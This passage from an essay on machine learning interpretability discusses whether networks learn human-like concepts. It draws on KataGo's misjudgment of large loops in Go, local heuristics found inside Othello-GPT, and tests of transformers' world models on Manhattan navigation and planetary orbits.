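The argument also implies that networks should move towards the textbook rule once their training contains enough loops for the difference to matter. KataGo's later training included many more loops, and its judgment improved, but unevenly. So the recursive rule probably has more than a slight advantage, or it may be easier for a network that already relies on that rule to learn exceptions than to replace it. The second explanation could account for the results of the nine-round experiment, where every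 victim descended from Latest. A better test of Wu's argument would be to train a new network on plenty of varied loops from the start.

Another commenter agreed that the case weakens the hypothesis but thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept. In this view, good concepts follow real divisions in the world, but a learner only reaches them reliably if its designers optimise for that. Making the network more robust should bring it closer to the human concept. The commenter later became less sure. The retrained networks give this view some support, since they improved on certain loops they hadn't trained on.

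KataGo's concept is close to the right one in that it is wrong in very few natural games, but a correct method might still need very different calculations. Tseng and colleagues stress that the defended networks still failed to represent the loop after training on numerous examples in which it was critical. If KataGo were only a small correction away from the human concept, we would expect those examples to have helped more.

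One could also say that the Go engines converged on the wrong rule, since so many of them misjudge loops. Someone who accepts this could keep the hypothesis's claim that learners converge and give up its claim that they converge on human concepts.

There is much better evidence that the engines share an error than that the same learned rule causes it. One engine might double-count liberties while another relies on a mistaken rule about closed walls, and researchers would have to look inside several engines to find out. The engines also learn in similar ways, so their shared error is only modest evidence of what very different learners would do.

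Another commenter took the attack as evidence for the hypothesis, because the adversary had found a natural concept among KataGo's errors. The post's author replied that the adversary might have won with a series of reasonable-looking moves that no human could recognise as a strategy. Instead, people understood the plan and copied it.

This shows that "large loop" describes well where KataGo goes wrong, but not that the adversary has the general concept. People can see that the loop attacks are all versions of the same attack, but each adversary may have learned only its own way to win.

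### Local rules in an Othello network

Othello is a useful comparison because its rules for legal moves are exact and researchers have studied the inside of a network that predicts legal moves. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer that learns to predict a legal next move from only a list of moves, without being given the board.

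*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that the top prediction of a network trained on synthetic Othello games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The network hadn't simply memorised the games. When the researchers left some of the possible games out of the training data and tested the network on those, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and three colleagues examined how the network does this and described it as "a bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, becomes active when a player has just moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only to those squares. It produces errors when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers correct them. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact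 algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the state of the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no tests. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

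The team then tested whether the network relies on these rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose one line of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose trees matched that line. The move's predicted probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when this line made it legal, compared with 3.1 points when a different line did. The difference was clearer away from the centre, where the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted positions and 0.76% of the others. So the local rules matter, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues cite other research that found circuits that track changes of ownership without using such rules.

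Local rules work well in Othello because there aren't many patterns to cover. A move is legal if it traps at least one straight line of opposing discs, and there are only 1,036 ways to do this on an 8 by 8 board. A network with 25 million parameters can learn most of them separately. Large loops in Go come in far too many shapes to learn this way. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that a collection of local rules can produce very reliable play, but it doesn't show that such a collection must eventually fail.

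Even in Othello, the network doesn't learn the rules perfectly. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. This total rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. It is a stricter measure than the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the network's top prediction. Simple probes on the network's activations could also distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move. But a collection of local rules would make that information available just as a general rule would, so we can't tell from the probes which the network uses.

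In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned highly similar board features. This also supports the idea that different networks converge on similar concepts, at least among transformers. It doesn't conflict with the bag of heuristics, because networks can represent the same board and still use many local rules to work it out. Networks can also converge on the same mistake, as the Go engines did with cyclic groups.

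### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks' predictions reflect a consistent picture of the world. If two sequences of steps lead to the same situation, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should recognise the continuations that are possible in only one of them. Checking only the next step can miss a difference that appears much later.

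Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some networks on the shortest routes between two places and others on random walks. Nearly all of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe could usually identify the trip's current intersection from the activations. But the network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for treating two routes to the same place alike, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

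The team then replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. These are the shares of trips that still followed a valid route:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The detours put the networks in situations that rarely occur on efficient routes. These situations are much more common in random walks, and the network trained on those walks handles detours far better, even though its map is still wrong.

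Othello gave a similar result. The network trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves still played almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves. The network trained on championship games failed immediately, and it often treated the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. Championship games are much scarcer, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. But variety probably matters too, since good players avoid most of the positions that random moves produce.

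This supports the idea that KataGo misjudges loops partly because strong play rarely produces them. Random games wouldn't be a good remedy in Go, even though they contain plenty of strange positions, because KataGo learns from results. The result of a loop fight is informative only if the players are good enough to exploit a vulnerable loop and defend a safe one.

These networks have to work out the current location or board from a list of steps, while KataGo receives the whole board on every move. When KataGo misjudges a loop, the mistake must therefore come from how it interprets the stones, not from wrong information about where they are.

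Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a different test of understanding, which was whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and its predictions of their positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton's law is

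$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the m's are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The team searched for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces. They found a different nonsensical formula for each of five sets of solar systems. In one of them, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly produced the correct law every time.

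The network can't have been using a general law of gravity in any form that carried over to the new task. That isn't very surprising, since predicting an orbit doesn't require the concept of force. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them. The test also depends on the extra training, because a particular set of new examples may fail to bring out useful information that the network contains.

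The same study's Othello results are closer to the Go case. When the team trained networks to output the full board, their boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for their original training task. KataGo may likewise have learned enough about liberties to predict how ordinary fights end. Its training doesn't directly reward an exact count, and whether a chain has nine liberties or twelve often doesn't affect whether it is captured.

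KataGo's failure on cyclic groups is in one respect more serious than the orbit network's. The orbit network goes wrong when researchers give it a new task, but KataGo misjudges who is winning a game of Go, which is what it was trained to predict, so it needed a better rule even for its original task.

### One concept in several pieces

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) offers a way to describe a network that handles some versions of a problem but not others. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. Information that belongs together is split up in a fractured representation, and behaviours that should be independent affect each other in an entangled one. In the paper's comparison of networks that draw the same picture, those trained in the usual way are much less orderly inside than those evolved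 through an open-ended search.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that such faults are hard to notice because two representations can give the same results on the usual data but different results when someone intervenes to change the situation. Cutting a loop while keeping the rest of the fight the same is such an intervention, and it revealed an error that ordinary games had mostly hidden.

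The retrained Go networks look fractured from how they play, because they learned to handle one kind of loop and then lost to another. The picture-drawing networks are small enough for researchers to see what each part does, but nobody has examined how KataGo judges loops in that detail. Any fractures in KataGo would also have to differ from those in Othello-GPT, which has separate rules for separate squares. KataGo's convolutions use the same weights everywhere on the board, so its network can't easily learn one rule for the upper left corner and another for the lower right. It would more likely have separate rules for loops with different sizes, contents and surroundings.
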